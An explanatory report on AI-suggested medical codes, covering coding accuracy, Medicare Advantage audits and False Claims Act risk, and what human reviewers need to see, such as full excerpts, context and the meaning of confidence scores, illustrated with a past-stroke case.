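# Showing confidence scores and record excerpts to the people who review AI-suggested medical codes

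## What is AI-assisted medical coding, and who reviews it?

Medical coding means translating a patient's record into standard codes for diagnoses and procedures. In the United States, hospitals and doctors put these codes on insurance claims. In Scotland, the codes go into a national data set used for health planning and epidemiology. Trained coders, and sometimes doctors, have long done this work by hand. In AI-assisted coding, software reads the record and proposes codes, and a human reviewer then accepts, changes or rejects them.

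Each proposal, called a code suggestion, is one code for one patient encounter that nobody has yet accepted or rejected. Many systems display a supporting excerpt and a confidence score beside it. The supporting excerpt is the passage of the record that the system shows as grounds for the code. The confidence score is a number, or a band such as "high" or "low", that expresses how likely the suggestion is to be correct. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual accuracy, such as whether suggestions scored 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. A reviewer might see the code N17.0, acute kidney failure with tubular necrosis, next to the words "AKI, likely ATN" (acute kidney injury, likely acute tubular necrosis) from the discharge summary and a confidence score of 0.91.

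### From note to code

American coders take diagnosis codes from ICD-10-CM, the US version of the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases. It has around 68,000 codes, about five times as many as the previous edition, according to *Automated clinical coding* (Dong, Falis and colleagues, 2022). The codes form a tree. In an example from *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, the letter N covers diseases of the genital and urinary system, N17 is acute renal failure, and a fourth character gives the mechanism, such as N17.0 for tubular necrosis or N17.1 for cortical necrosis. Procedures have their own systems. CPT (Current Procedural Terminology) describes the services of physicians and outpatient departments, and ICD-10-PCS describes procedures on hospital inpatients.

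Some diagnosis codes also affect what a health plan earns. Under risk adjustment, Medicare pays private plans more for sicker members. It judges sickness by sorting diagnosis codes into condition categories, each with a payment weight. The coder assigns the code, and the category follows automatically. A single diagnosis that the record doesn't support can therefore raise the payment for a member, and government auditors check medical records for such cases.

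The coding standard of the UK's National Health Service (NHS) lists four steps: analyse, locate, assign and verify. In the kidney example, the coder reads the documents from the hospital stay, notes the kidney failure, and looks up the term in the classification's index, which leads to N17. The coder then searches the record for a cause that would determine the fourth character, and checks the chosen code against the coding rules and the other codes on the case.

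Even finding the relevant words in a patient's record is laborious. *Less is More* (Douglas, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports a median length of 1,627 words for the discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV, a research database from a Boston hospital, and cites an estimate that as little as 10% of such a text bears on coding. Other documents count too, such as radiology and pathology reports, and they may contradict the summary. Clinicians also use their own shorthand. For example, they may write "former smoker" where the classification has "personal history of tobacco use" (Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman, 2026, *CoLa-ICD*).

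A record can mention a disease that the patient doesn't have. Douglas and colleagues labelled 10,922 mentions of clinical concepts by status. Only 5,180 were labelled as present, while 2,187 were ruled out, 1,796 were hypothetical, 1,152 were possible, and 607 concerned someone else, often a relative. Coding rules determine how to treat each kind of mention. In the US, a "likely" diagnosis at discharge counts as a diagnosis for a hospital inpatient but not for an outpatient, so "AKI, likely ATN" can justify N17.0 only for the inpatient.

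Experts who know the rules still disagree about which codes apply. In *Developing and testing a framework for coding general practitioners’ free-text diagnoses*, two raters used 105 diagnostic codes. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was at least 0.81 for 69 codes and between 0.61 and 0.81 for another 28. That is good agreement, but the list is hundreds of times shorter than ICD-10-CM. Consistency drops where a code depends on interpretation. *Development and Psychometric Validation of a Multidimensional Clinical Coding Quality Assessment Instrument* identifies secondary diagnoses, the conditions a patient has besides the main one, as a known problem in audits.

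### How well people do it, and how fast

Figures for human coding accuracy are old and vary widely. *Symphony for Medical Coding* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 systematic review of 32 studies that found a median accuracy of 80.3% for the primary diagnosis, with the middle half of the results between 63.3% and 94.1%. For the UK, Dong and colleagues give an average of around 83% and a range from 50% to 98%. Accuracy was higher in Scotland's 2019–2020 assessment, where coders got the main condition right in 92.5% of cases at three characters and 88.8% at four, although under-coding affected around 20% of common conditions. These studies usually treat a second coder's reading as correct, so some of the errors they count are disagreements between coders.

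As of 2022, a coder in NHS Scotland handled about 60 cases a day, or one every seven to eight minutes, and backlogs could run to several months or more. For the US, Edin and colleagues cite studies from 2014 and 2018 with times ranging from under a minute for an outpatient encounter to over half an hour for an inpatient stay. TechTarget's *Amid staffing shortages, AI becomes medical coding's backup hire* repeats an estimate that the US is short of up to 30% of the coders it needs.

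### Three ways to divide the work

In the most familiar arrangement, software suggests codes and a coder or clinician makes every decision. Providers have bought this kind of computer-assisted coding since the early 2000s. The US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes it as "already in widespread use" in *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (July 2026).

A firmer number for the use of AI in medical coding is hard to find. GAO cites the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), in which use rose from 21% of 1,183 physicians in 2024 to 28% of 1,342 in 2026. However, the survey combined "documentation of billing codes, medical charts, or visit notes" in one item, so a doctor who uses AI only to write visit notes counts the same as one who uses it to choose codes. The survey also left out professional coders, so the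 28% reflects physicians' use of AI for paperwork in general and is weak evidence about the use of code suggestions.

In autonomous coding, the software assigns codes without human review when its confidence passes a threshold and sends the remaining cases to people. UC Davis Health, a Californian academic medical centre, uses it in radiology, where coding the many repetitive mammograms and scans takes the equivalent of 12 to 15 full-time staff. Tami McMasters Gomez, who runs the department, told TechTarget that two or three years earlier a system could need a year of training before it coded 60% of cases and left 40% to people; one recent vendor reached that level in seven to ten business days. She does not trust autonomous coding with complex inpatient stays, where one missed or wrong diagnosis can shift revenue by $40,000. A commentary in the National Law Review stresses that the provider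 remains responsible for the claim however the code was assigned.

Software can also check codes that people have already assigned. *Disease phenotyping using deep learning* (2018) used a model to detect diabetes in 16,797 encounters. The model's results differed from the coders' decisions in 2,082 of them, 748 with high confidence, 787 with medium and 547 with low. Experts reviewed some of these cases, and extrapolating from their verdicts suggests that about 1,523 of the 2,082 (73%) were coding errors. This result covers only one disease. The method also misses any error that the coder and the model both make, because experts review only cases where the two differ.

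### The reviewers

Several people can work on a medical code before the claim is paid. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps as documentation review, code abstraction, validation against payers' rules, quality audit and claim edits, often done by different people with different tools.

Production coders work through a queue at the pace described above and have to produce the whole set of codes for each case. They may accept a wrong suggestion or miss a condition that the software never suggested. Clinicians also assign codes, routinely in some systems. In the intensive care study, the treating physician assigned them at discharge. Because clinicians know what happened to the patient, they may easily approve a code that is clinically true but that the written record does not support. They are also short of time. GAO puts the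 average US clinician's week at 57 hours, including seven hours of administration.

Internal auditors recheck finished cases for the hospital or health plan, looking for codes that overstate the case and codes that were missed. Many began as coders, and Gomez expects more coders to become auditors who check the output of software. Government auditors start from a payment. In Medicare's Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audits, they mainly check whether the record supports a diagnosis the government has paid for, sometimes years earlier. Auditors generally review samples, so they can spend longer on a case than the coder who first handled it. They also need different things from a display, since an excerpt helps an auditor check one paid diagnosis but doesn't help a coder find a code that is missing from the list.

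### From rules to language models

Researchers have tried to automate coding since around 1970. Early systems used hand-written rules based on keywords, logical expressions and text patterns, some copied from coding manuals. A good rule is seldom wrong when it applies, but it misses every phrasing its writer did not foresee, and rules for tens of thousands of codes are hard to write. Machine learning offered a way around these problems. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard* (2020) reports that in 1996 Larkey and Croft combined simple text classifiers to predict codes from discharge summaries.

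Neural networks became the main approach from about 2017. They learn the link between text and codes from past cases. Most published work trained them on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from 2001 to 2012 at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. CAML, an influential 2018 model, introduced label-wise attention, in which the network weighs the relevance of every word in the note to each code separately. Later models kept this idea and added language models pretrained on biomedical text.

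General-purpose large language models can attempt medical coding without any training on coded records. Cook and colleagues describe recent benchmarks in which such models, without tools, matched the exact code in 30–45% of cases and often produced codes that do not exist. Developers have since tried to improve the results by training models further on coding examples, or by giving them the coder's reference books and splitting the job into steps, as the Danish company Corti did in 2025. Corti's steps were to find the evidence, look up the term in the index, narrow it down to the most precise code, and remove codes that cannot be used together.

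### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Papers score these systems by comparing their codes with those that human coders assigned. Precision is the share of suggested codes that match. Recall is the share of the human coders' codes that the system found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A system with a precision of 0.56 and a recall of 0.75 has an F1 of 0.64. The usual version, micro-F1, pools all code decisions, so common codes dominate it.

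| Source and system | Test material | Codes available | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, CoLa-ICD | Discharge summaries, one Boston hospital | 26,096 | 0.60 |
| Cook and colleagues, further-trained Llama model | Synthetic notes | ICD-10-CM | 0.70 |
| Edin and colleagues, Symphony | Simulated outpatient visits | 225 | 0.74 |
| Edin and colleagues, Symphony | The same visits | All of ICD-10-CM | 0.64 |
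| Edin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 without tools | The same visits | All of ICD-10-CM | 0.54 |
| Edin and colleagues, Symphony | US emergency department notes | All of ICD-10-CM | 0.45 |

These rows do not form a ranking. Corti ran the tests of its own product, Symphony, but the two results on the simulated visits show how much the code list matters. A list of only 225 codes leaves out most of the similar codes a system might confuse with the right one, such as the many codes for diabetes with different complications. Cook and colleagues trained and tested on artificial notes from the same process, which is easier than working with real hospital records. Even so, the gain from training was large; the untrained model scored 0.18. Baksi, Soba and colleagues (2025) report 0.62 in *MedCodER*, on a data set they created.

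Scores on a fixed test have improved more slowly than the change in technology might suggest. On Cheng and colleagues' data, the 2018 CAML model scores 0.53 and their 2026 system, CoLa-ICD, scores 0.60. Rare codes lower the average, because CoLa-ICD scores 0.66 on codes with more than 500 training examples but only 0.20 on codes with ten or fewer. Getting every code in a document right is harder still. The best model that Douglas and colleagues tested had a micro-F1 of 0.596 but coded only 0.44% of documents entirely correctly.

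GAO quotes one developer's claim of more than 95% accuracy at a health system with five hospitals, and adds that few independent studies exist. The claim does not necessarily contradict the table. Edin and colleagues point out that a system can be nearly perfect on frequent, well-defined patterns and still have a moderate F1 score because of errors on rare codes, and a customer may automate only the frequent patterns. The reference codes can also be wrong, so even an excellent coder would not score 1.0 against them.

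Precision matters more directly to a reviewer than F1 because it measures only the codes the system suggests, which are the ones the reviewer sees. On the simulated visits, with the full code list, 56% of Symphony's codes and 42.5% of GPT-5.4's matched the human coders' choices. Many of the mismatches are probably close. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) tested a model built for inpatient records on other notes. The model's score fell sharply, but its wrong codes were often in the same family as the correct ones. For example, a model might suggest N17.9, kidney failure of unspecified cause, when the correct code is N17.0. An excerpt about kidney failure fits both codes, so the reviewer has to check whether the record names the cause.

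## Why must a code be traceable to text in the record?

In the kidney example, the reviewer can't choose N17.0 just because tubular necrosis is the most likely cause. In the United States, a diagnosis counts toward payment only if the medical record supports it. The official guidelines for ICD-10-CM base a diagnosis code on the provider's statement that the patient has the condition. Lab results and prescriptions can make a diagnosis very likely, but they don't replace that statement.

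Suppose a patient takes furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, and has a raised level of BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Software trained on past cases could suggest heart failure with a confidence score of 0.95, and the patient may well have it. Even with that score, the coder can't assign the code if no clinician wrote the diagnosis in the record. The coder can ask the clinician, who may document heart failure or explain that the drug treats something else.

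The rule affects the most money in Medicare Advantage, where private insurers cover people who would otherwise use government-run Medicare. The program has about 34 million members, according to KIOS's *Medicare Advantage insurers face new curbs on overcharges in Trump plan* (2026). Its insurers search old records for diagnoses missing from the original data, a practice called chart review. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a diagnosis added this way must come from a face-to-face visit and have support in the medical record. Both conditions apply whether a person or software found the diagnosis.

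The date of the visit matters too. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, based its 2019 risk-adjusted payments on visits in 2018 (CMS, *Risk Adjustment Data Validation Questions and Answers*, 2026). A clear statement of heart failure in a 2016 letter would not support the 2019 payment, even if the wording matched the code.

### A RADV audit, step by step

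CMS enforces the rule after it has paid, through RADV audits. Each audit covers one contract between CMS and an insurer for one payment year. CMS draws a sample of members and checks the hierarchical condition categories (HCCs) it paid for. For the 2018 payment year, CMS picked members using data analysis and the results of earlier audits, including those of the health department's Inspector General. The samples for 2020 and later contain 35 to 200 members, depending on contract size or similar criteria. That range comes from Ferraina (2026), *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits*, a memo to all Medicare Advantage insurers dated 27 January 2026. Steven Ferraina was then acting director of the CMS group that runs the audits.

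The insurer receives a notice a few weeks before it can start submitting records. It then has five months to collect them from doctors and hospitals. CMS cut this period to three months in 2025 but restored it after insurers objected. The insurer may submit up to two records for each audited category, down from five, and one valid record is enough.

Finding that record can be difficult. CMS opened the audits of 2019 payments in June 2025, so insurers had to look for notes from 2018. By then a doctor might have died or left the insurer's network, although insurers and their contracted providers must keep records for ten years. If the insurer's software stored the source document and date for each code, staff can go straight to the right note instead of searching the record again.

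Certified coders then review the submissions for CMS. They check the incoming records, read each one, and assign the diagnosis codes it supports. The record supports the payment if any of those codes falls in the category that CMS paid for. A coder who originally chose the wrong type of heart failure may still have chosen the right category, so an audit can pass an incorrect code.

If neither record supports the category, CMS recalculates the payment without it. In simplified form:

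annual payment = 12 × monthly base rate × risk score

With a hypothetical monthly base rate of $1,000 and a risk score of 1.3, of which heart failure contributes 0.3, the insurer receives $15,600 for the year. Without heart failure it would have received $12,000, so the overpayment is $3,600. The insurer has 60 days to appeal the coders' decisions or the calculation.

### From one code to a whole contract

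Repaying a few thousand dollars per member hardly matters to a large insurer if CMS recovers money only for the members it samples. Suppose CMS samples 200 members from a group of 50,000 and finds an average overpayment of $300. The insurer would owe $60,000 for the sample alone. If CMS extrapolates by applying that average to the whole group, the insurer would owe $15 million before any allowance for sampling error, because the overpayment from each unsupported code in the sample would be counted 250 times.

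CMS adopted extrapolation in a 2023 rule, but a federal court in Texas struck down parts of that rule on 25 September 2025, and the government appealed that November. The court objected to the procedure behind the rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Seeks to “CRUSH” Fraud, Waste, and Abuse in Federal Health Programs* (2026). On 16 November 2026 CMS proposed the provisions again in a much wider anti-fraud rule, CRUSH (Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare). The proposal would let CMS extrapolate from payment year 2018 onward. It would also let CMS calculate extrapolated amounts from smaller samples of subgroups, according to The Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS’s CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026).

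Insurers' main objection is that CMS derives the payment weights from diagnoses in traditional Medicare, which also include unsupported codes. If some people coded with heart failure don't have it, the data understate the average cost of a heart failure patient, and the weight is too low. Insurers therefore want CMS to subtract an allowance, the fee-for-service adjuster, from what they owe. CMS rejects this, and The National Law Review's *Proposed CMS “CRUSH” Rule* (2026) confirms that the proposed rule would write the rejection into regulation. The Legal 500 expects the dispute to delay the audits further. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and CMS can still change the rule.

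The proposal would also make missing records harder to excuse. An insurer that can't obtain a record could ask for a hardship exception, but Crowell & Moring note that a provider's routine failure to respond would not qualify, and the insurer could not appeal the decision on its request. A diagnosis that was true and properly documented in 2018 could still cost the insurer money if nobody could produce the note.

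Estimates of the money involved vary because they measure different things. Ferraina cites federal estimates that unsupported diagnoses lead to about $17 billion in overpayments a year. *Medicare Program Integrity*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, puts improper payments in Medicare Advantage at $23.9 billion in 2026, or 5.7% of the program's payments. KFF stresses that improper payments do not measure fraud, since they include payments with insufficient documentation. CMS expects the proposed audit changes to bring in about $9 billion per payment year on average, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

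Recoveries have lagged far behind. The last significant recovery was for payment year 2007. Completed audits for 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates between 5% and 8%, but as of January 2026 CMS had not begun collecting that money. Those audits predate the current coding software, and none of the estimates separates codes suggested by software from codes found by people.

### The government's own AI tool

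In his memo, Ferraina confirmed that CMS also plans to buy an AI-powered "medical coder support tool" to speed up human reviews in its audits. Certified human coders will make every coding decision that could lead to an overpayment finding, and CMS will test the tool fully before using it in audits. Ferraina did not describe the tests or what the tool will show coders.

The promise covers decisions that could cost an insurer money. It is less clear whether software could approve a diagnosis on its own, because finding that the record supports a code costs the insurer nothing. One could read the promise as covering these approvals too, since any decision on an audited category could go against the insurer. On a narrow reading, the tool could approve the easy cases and send only the doubtful ones to people. If it wrongly approved an easy case, the overpayment would remain and no coder would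 see the error.

Even when a human makes the final decision, the tool can influence it. If the tool finds no supporting passage in a 60-page record, a hurried coder may conclude that none exists and report an overpayment. In the insurer's own coding department, the more expensive mistake is accepting a passage that only appears to support the code. Both kinds of reviewer face automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of searching for evidence themselves.

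In its *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* (2026), scheduled for publication on 27 February 2026, CMS asks the public "How should AI-generated coding recommendations be displayed to human reviewers". It also asks which compliance risks need attention, how a tool should learn from coders' feedback, and how to prevent hallucinations, which here would include diagnoses or passages that the record doesn't contain. CMS asks about tools that address underpayments as well as overpayments, so its interest goes beyond recovering money.

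The November proposal grew out of that request, but its audit provisions cover sampling, extrapolation and exceptions. The Legal 500's summary for health plans lists no provision on AI coding tools or on what coders will see. For now, the clearest public commitment on AI in RADV is in the January memo, which covers who decides but not what that person sees.

### Why adding codes pays better than removing them

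Insurers send the results of chart reviews to CMS in chart review records, which DLA Piper describes as a way to add or delete diagnoses. Some of these records are linked to a visit that the insurer has already reported to CMS. Unlinked records identify no such report, so anyone checking the code has less to start from.

An insurer that pays for a chart review has a reason to look only for missing codes, because adding a code brings in money soon, while deleting one gives up money now to avoid a repayment that may never come. If CMS picked 200 of 50,000 members at random, a given member would have a 0.4% chance of entering the sample. The real odds are different because CMS targets riskier payments, but most unsupported codes would still cost the insurer nothing without extrapolation. If CMS extrapolated from the sample, the repayment would also account for codes outside it.

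Software can increase the tendency to add codes or to remove them. A program that reads every note can, at little cost, find thousands of documented diagnoses that were left off past claims, or just as many paid diagnoses that the record doesn't support. The insurer decides which search to run. The review screen may also bias the result, for example by listing proposed additions without letting the reviewer flag a code already on the claim.

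In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced a $556 million settlement with Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health system. According to KIOS, the government alleged that Kaiser added about half a million diagnoses to its Medicare Advantage patients' charts between 2009 and 2018, and that these led to about $1 billion in improper payments. Kaiser admitted no wrongdoing. The period ended before large language models came into use, so the case is not evidence about AI, but it is relevant to supporting excerpts because a diagnosis added to a chart becomes text in the record, which software can later find and display like any other passage. To judge such a passage, a reviewer needs to know who wrote it and when.

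In the same month, CMS proposed restricting chart reviews. Its administrator, Mehmet Oz, said the change would make payments more accurate. Richard Kronick, a former federal health policy researcher, called the proposal "mildly encouraging" but suspected insurers would eventually find a way around it. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, warned of benefit cuts and higher costs, though the industry mostly criticized the nearly flat payment rates in the same proposal.

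### When an unsupported code becomes a false claim

An audit can require repayment for an honest mistake. Under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or knowingly avoids repaying money owed to the government can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. Private whistleblowers, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf and receive part of what it recovers.

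In Medicare Advantage, most of these cases rest on the theory that an insurer or provider made patients look sicker than they were. Mondaq's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* traces that theory to the introduction of the risk adjustment model in 2004. One alleged method is the one-way review, in which staff search records and send questions to doctors in order to add diagnoses. Whether staff also look for unsupported codes matters legally because Medicare law gives an insurer 60 days to report and return an overpayment once it has identified one. An insurer that finds unsupported codes must therefore give money back, but it may be accused of deliberate ignorance if it avoids looking for them.

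A coder who accepts one bad suggestion in a busy week has probably made an honest mistake. The company is in a weaker position if its own checks show that a tool often suggests unsupported diagnoses and the company keeps submitting them. Pointing to a reviewer's click on "accept" would be a poor defence if the company also knew that reviewers had a few seconds per code and seldom opened the record. The software's logs could help either side, because they might show that a reviewer read the full note and rejected weak suggestions, or that the reviewer approved 300 codes in an hour.

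The Inspector General's office has long audited diagnoses that are easy to miscode. One is acute stroke coded at a doctor's office with no matching hospital claim. A patient with a new stroke normally goes to hospital, so such a code often describes a stroke from years ago that the coder should have recorded as history. The note does contain the word "stroke", so an excerpt showing only that word would seem to support the code. The full sentence, perhaps "stroke in 2015, no residual weakness", would show that the stroke was in the past.

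In February 2026 the Inspector General issued guidance for Medicare Advantage that covers both unsupported diagnoses and prompts in the record. A prompt is a message suggesting that the clinician consider or document a condition, such as "possible heart failure: BNP raised, patient on furosemide". Prompts can be useful because a busy doctor may have treated a condition without naming it. But if the doctor clicks "agree" without assessing the patient, the software has in effect written the sentence that a coding program will later show as evidence. The coder sees a clear diagnosis in a signed note and has little reason to doubt it, yet the diagnosis could be false even though the code is fully traceable to the record.

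### Fuller coding or inflated coding?

Hospitals and private insurers have a related dispute about AI-assisted coding. Many payers, including Medicare for most hospital stays, pay more when the codes describe a more severe case, so a tool that finds an extra complication can raise the bill for the same stay. In 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of US health insurers, estimated that AI-assisted coding had added to costs. Hospitals and billing companies reply that fuller coding can be accurate. Insurers have interests on both sides, because extra diagnoses raise both what Medicare pays them for their own members and what they pay hospitals.

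The hospitals' reply is plausible. Human coders miss conditions, as the under-coding in Scotland showed. A good tool would catch some of them, so average coded severity would rise even if every new code were correct. It would also rise if the tool encouraged coders to accept weakly supported complications. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from billing data alone. If coded severity rises while treatment and length of stay remain the same, the patients probably didn't become sicker, but the old codes may have been incomplete or the new ones may be inflated.

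A better test would have experienced coders review a random sample of cases from before and after a hospital adopted the software, without knowing which codes it had suggested. They would count unsupported codes and missed ones. If the software mainly recovered omissions, missed codes would fall and the rate of unsupported codes would not rise. If it inflated bills, that rate would rise. The coders would have to review the whole record, because checking only the excerpts the software displayed would bias the results in its favour.

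GAO noted that such evidence is scarce. A vendor's accuracy figure can't settle a payment dispute if it is based on agreement with codes that people accepted from the same software. A higher bill after a hospital adopts AI is a reason to audit the added codes, but it is weak evidence that they are wrong until someone compares them with the records.

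## What must a reviewer see to judge a suggested code?

Judging a suggested code independently can mean two things. It can mean that the reviewer is able to work out the right code from the record without relying on the software, which depends on what the screen shows. It can also mean that the reviewer chooses a code before seeing the suggestion, which depends on the order of the work. Researchers have tested this order as a remedy for over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong suggestions.

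A coder can check a suggested code against the record without forming an opinion independently of the suggestion, or the reverse. A coder who sees the suggestion, reads the whole note and rejects the code has checked it against the record, even if the suggestion influenced where they looked. A coder who writes down a code before seeing the suggestion, but has only a one-word excerpt to read, has formed an independent opinion on too little evidence. A reviewer needs several pieces of information to check a code against the record, and an invented case shows what each one adds.

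### A stroke in 2019

Suppose a 71-year-old woman sees her family doctor in October 2026 about her blood pressure. The doctor's note lists "history of stroke 2019, no residual deficits" under "past medical history". It ends with the doctor's decision to continue clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, to lower her risk of another stroke. The software suggests I63.9, the code for an acute stroke, with a confidence score of 0.93, and highlights only the word "stroke".

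The right code is Z86.73, for a past stroke that left no lasting damage. Coding such a stroke as acute is an error that the Inspector General's office audits for. In Medicare Advantage, the acute code raises the payment for the member, while Z86.73 doesn't. A reviewer who sees only the highlighted word "stroke" can confirm that it appears in the note, so the suggestion looks supported.

Few coders know every code by heart, so the screen should show each code's full description. The title of I63.9 is "Cerebral infarction, unspecified" (a stroke caused by a blocked artery), which doesn't include the requirement that the stroke be current. Z86.73 is clearer because its title includes "personal history" and "without residual deficits". A reference page from the software vendor RapidClaims, *Z86.73 Personal history of transient ischemic attack (TIA), and cerebral infarction*, also lists the terms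 that belong under the code. These include a personal history of stroke "NOS" (not otherwise specified) without residual deficits, which fits a note that doesn't give the type of stroke.

A code number without its title can mislead even the people who write coding guides. *Cerebral Infarction Coding Guidelines* (2025), from the insurer McLaren Health Plan, lists I69.011 for a patient with memory deficits after a stroke, in a row about cerebral infarction. But the full title of I69.011 refers to memory deficit after a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. The code for memory deficit after an infarction is I69.311.

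The reviewer also needs the doctor's exact words, with enough context to understand them. In the full line, "history of" and "2019" make an acute stroke implausible. If software paraphrased the line as "stroke (2019)", the reviewer could no longer tell whether the stroke had left any deficits, and the choice of code depends on that.

### Who wrote it, when and where

Each excerpt needs a label with the document, author, date and encounter. The author matters because the official US rules require a diagnostic statement from the provider, meaning the doctor or other practitioner legally accountable for the diagnosis. These rules, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) from CMS and the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), make ten exceptions, including body mass index and the side of the body that a condition affects. A nurse may record the patient's score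 on the NIH stroke scale, which grades severity, but the provider must document the stroke itself. If the line about 2019 came from a form that the patient filled in, the coder couldn't rely on it alone.

The date helps separate a current condition from a past one, and the cut-off depends on the disease. A coder may keep using the acute code for a heart attack for up to four weeks if the condition still affects the patient's care. After that, the coder uses an aftercare code or the code for an old heart attack.

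Some insurers' advice on stroke codes depends on where the patient was. Cigna tells doctors not to submit codes for a current stroke unless the stroke happened in the office. McLaren Health Plan advises against the acute code in any outpatient setting, but its example of correct use is a patient in an emergency room, which counts as outpatient care unless the hospital admits the patient. Although this advice is not part of the official rules, a routine office visit about blood pressure gives the reviewer good reason to doubt I63.9.

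### The text around the excerpt

An accurate excerpt can still lead to the wrong code if it is too short. Primary Care Coding Alert's *Use the Index to Correctly Code This Ataxia With Stroke Case* answers a coder whose provider had written "ataxia with history of stroke". The coder wanted to report ataxia (poor coordination) and Z86.73 as separate conditions. The newsletter advised against this because the classification's index has an entry for ataxia following cerebrovascular disease. A reviewer shown only "history of stroke" would not have seen the reason to use that entry.

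Section headings can also change what an excerpt means. "Stroke" under "family history" refers to a relative, and the heading might be ten lines above the highlighted word. A reviewer therefore needs to see the section containing the excerpt, or at least be able to open the note at the right place with one click.

### Current, past, denied or suspected

The word "stroke" in a record can refer to a stroke that the patient is having now, had years ago, didn't have or might have. Software can label the excerpt with one of these statuses, but the reviewer still needs the doctor's words to check the label.

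CMS and NCHS tell outpatient coders not to code previously treated conditions that no longer exist. Coders may add a history code as a secondary code if the old condition affects current care or influences treatment. In the example, the clopidogrel links the old stroke to current care, so the reviewer needs to see the doctor's plan as well as the line about 2019. If nothing in the note connected the stroke with the visit, it might be best not to assign any stroke code.

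Whether a suspected condition can be coded depends on the setting, as it did for "AKI, likely ATN". Under the inpatient rule, coders treat a diagnosis described at discharge as "likely", "probable" or "still to be ruled out" as if it were established. CMS and NCHS justify this on the grounds that the tests and initial treatment most closely match those for the established diagnosis. The rule covers short-term, acute, long-term care and psychiatric hospitals. Outpatient coders must instead code what is certain, such as a symptom or an abnormal test result.

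| Doctor's wording | Office visit | Hospital inpatient, at discharge |
|---|---|---|
| "Probable stroke" | A symptom code, such as weakness | I63.9 |
| "Stroke still to be ruled out" | A symptom code | I63.9 |
| "Stroke ruled out" | No stroke code | No stroke code |
| "Stroke 2019, left arm still weak" | A code from category I69 | A code from category I69 |
| "Stroke 2019, no residual deficits" | Z86.73 if it affects care | Z86.73 if it affects care |

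For an inpatient, the difference between "still to be ruled out" and "ruled out" decides whether the hospital reports a stroke. If the software highlights only "stroke", the reviewer sees the same excerpt in every row.

A label such as "uncertain" would hide differences in the rules for particular words and diagnoses. A "borderline" diagnosis at discharge counts as confirmed in both settings unless the classification has a specific entry for it, as it does for borderline diabetes. For an "impending" or "threatened" condition, the coder first checks whether it occurred. A few diagnoses are exceptions to the inpatient rule. For example, even in hospital, the coder gives "suspected avian influenza" the code for influenza due to an unidentified virus rather than the avian influenza code.

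### From the words to the code

Besides the right text from the record, the reviewer needs to know which coding rule connects it to the code. CMS and NCHS require coders to look up the term in the Alphabetic Index and then verify the code in the Tabular List. Looking up "stroke" leads to I63.9, while looking up "history, personal" and then "stroke" leads to Z86.73. If the screen showed that a suggestion of I63.9 came from the entry for "stroke", the reviewer could see that it didn't account for "history of".

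Some rules let coders assume a connection that the doctor didn't write down. When the index links two conditions by the word "with", coders generally treat them as related unless the record clearly states otherwise. For example, a coder can use the combined code for diabetes and chronic kidney disease even if the doctor mentions them separately. But when a patient on a ventilator has pneumonia, a coder can use the code for ventilator-associated pneumonia only if the doctor specifically documents that diagnosis. In each case the software might highlight two facts from the same record, and the reviewer would need the rule to know whether they support the code.

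Close alternatives help because a reviewer who sees only one code has to remember what else might fit. For the 2019 stroke, the alternatives to I63.9 are Z86.73 and category I69, which covers the lasting effects of a stroke. CMS and NCHS tell coders not to use I69 if the patient has no neurologic deficits. RapidClaims also reproduces a note that Z86.73 and an I69 code must not be used together. With these options side by side, the reviewer can use "2019" to reject I63.9 and "no residual deficits" to choose Z86.73 over I69.

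### Evidence against the code

A program that searches only for supporting text will miss evidence against a suggestion. In the example, the patient came about her blood pressure and the doctor didn't send her to hospital, which would be strange if she were having a stroke. Neither fact involves the word "stroke", so a keyword search would miss both.

A note can also contain evidence against the right code. Suppose the examination section of the same note contains "mild left arm weakness". The weakness might have another cause, but if it is a lasting effect of the stroke, the history line is wrong and Z86.73 doesn't fit. CMS and NCHS tell coders to ask the provider when documentation conflicts, so the coder shouldn't simply choose the more convenient line. A reviewer who saw only the history line would accept Z86.73 without knowing to ask the provider.

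The software may also have missed whole documents, such as scanned letters, handwritten pages or reports that arrived after it ran. CMS and NCHS expect coders to review the entire record to find out why the patient came and what the doctor treated. Suppose a physiotherapist's scanned assessment from the same visit mentions a weak left hand. The reviewer can't base an I69 code on it, because the physiotherapist isn't the provider, but it is a good reason to ask the doctor. If the screen listed the scan as unread, the reviewer would know to open it. Otherwise the reviewer might see no contrary excerpts and assume that the record contained no contrary evidence.

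### What the 0.93 refers to

The reviewer also needs to know what the confidence score measures. In the stroke case, 0.93 could be the estimated probability that I63.9 is correct, or the software's confidence that "stroke" is a medical condition, which doesn't help the reviewer choose a code. Even a score for the code itself could predict different things, such as whether a coder would accept the suggestion or whether an auditor would uphold it.

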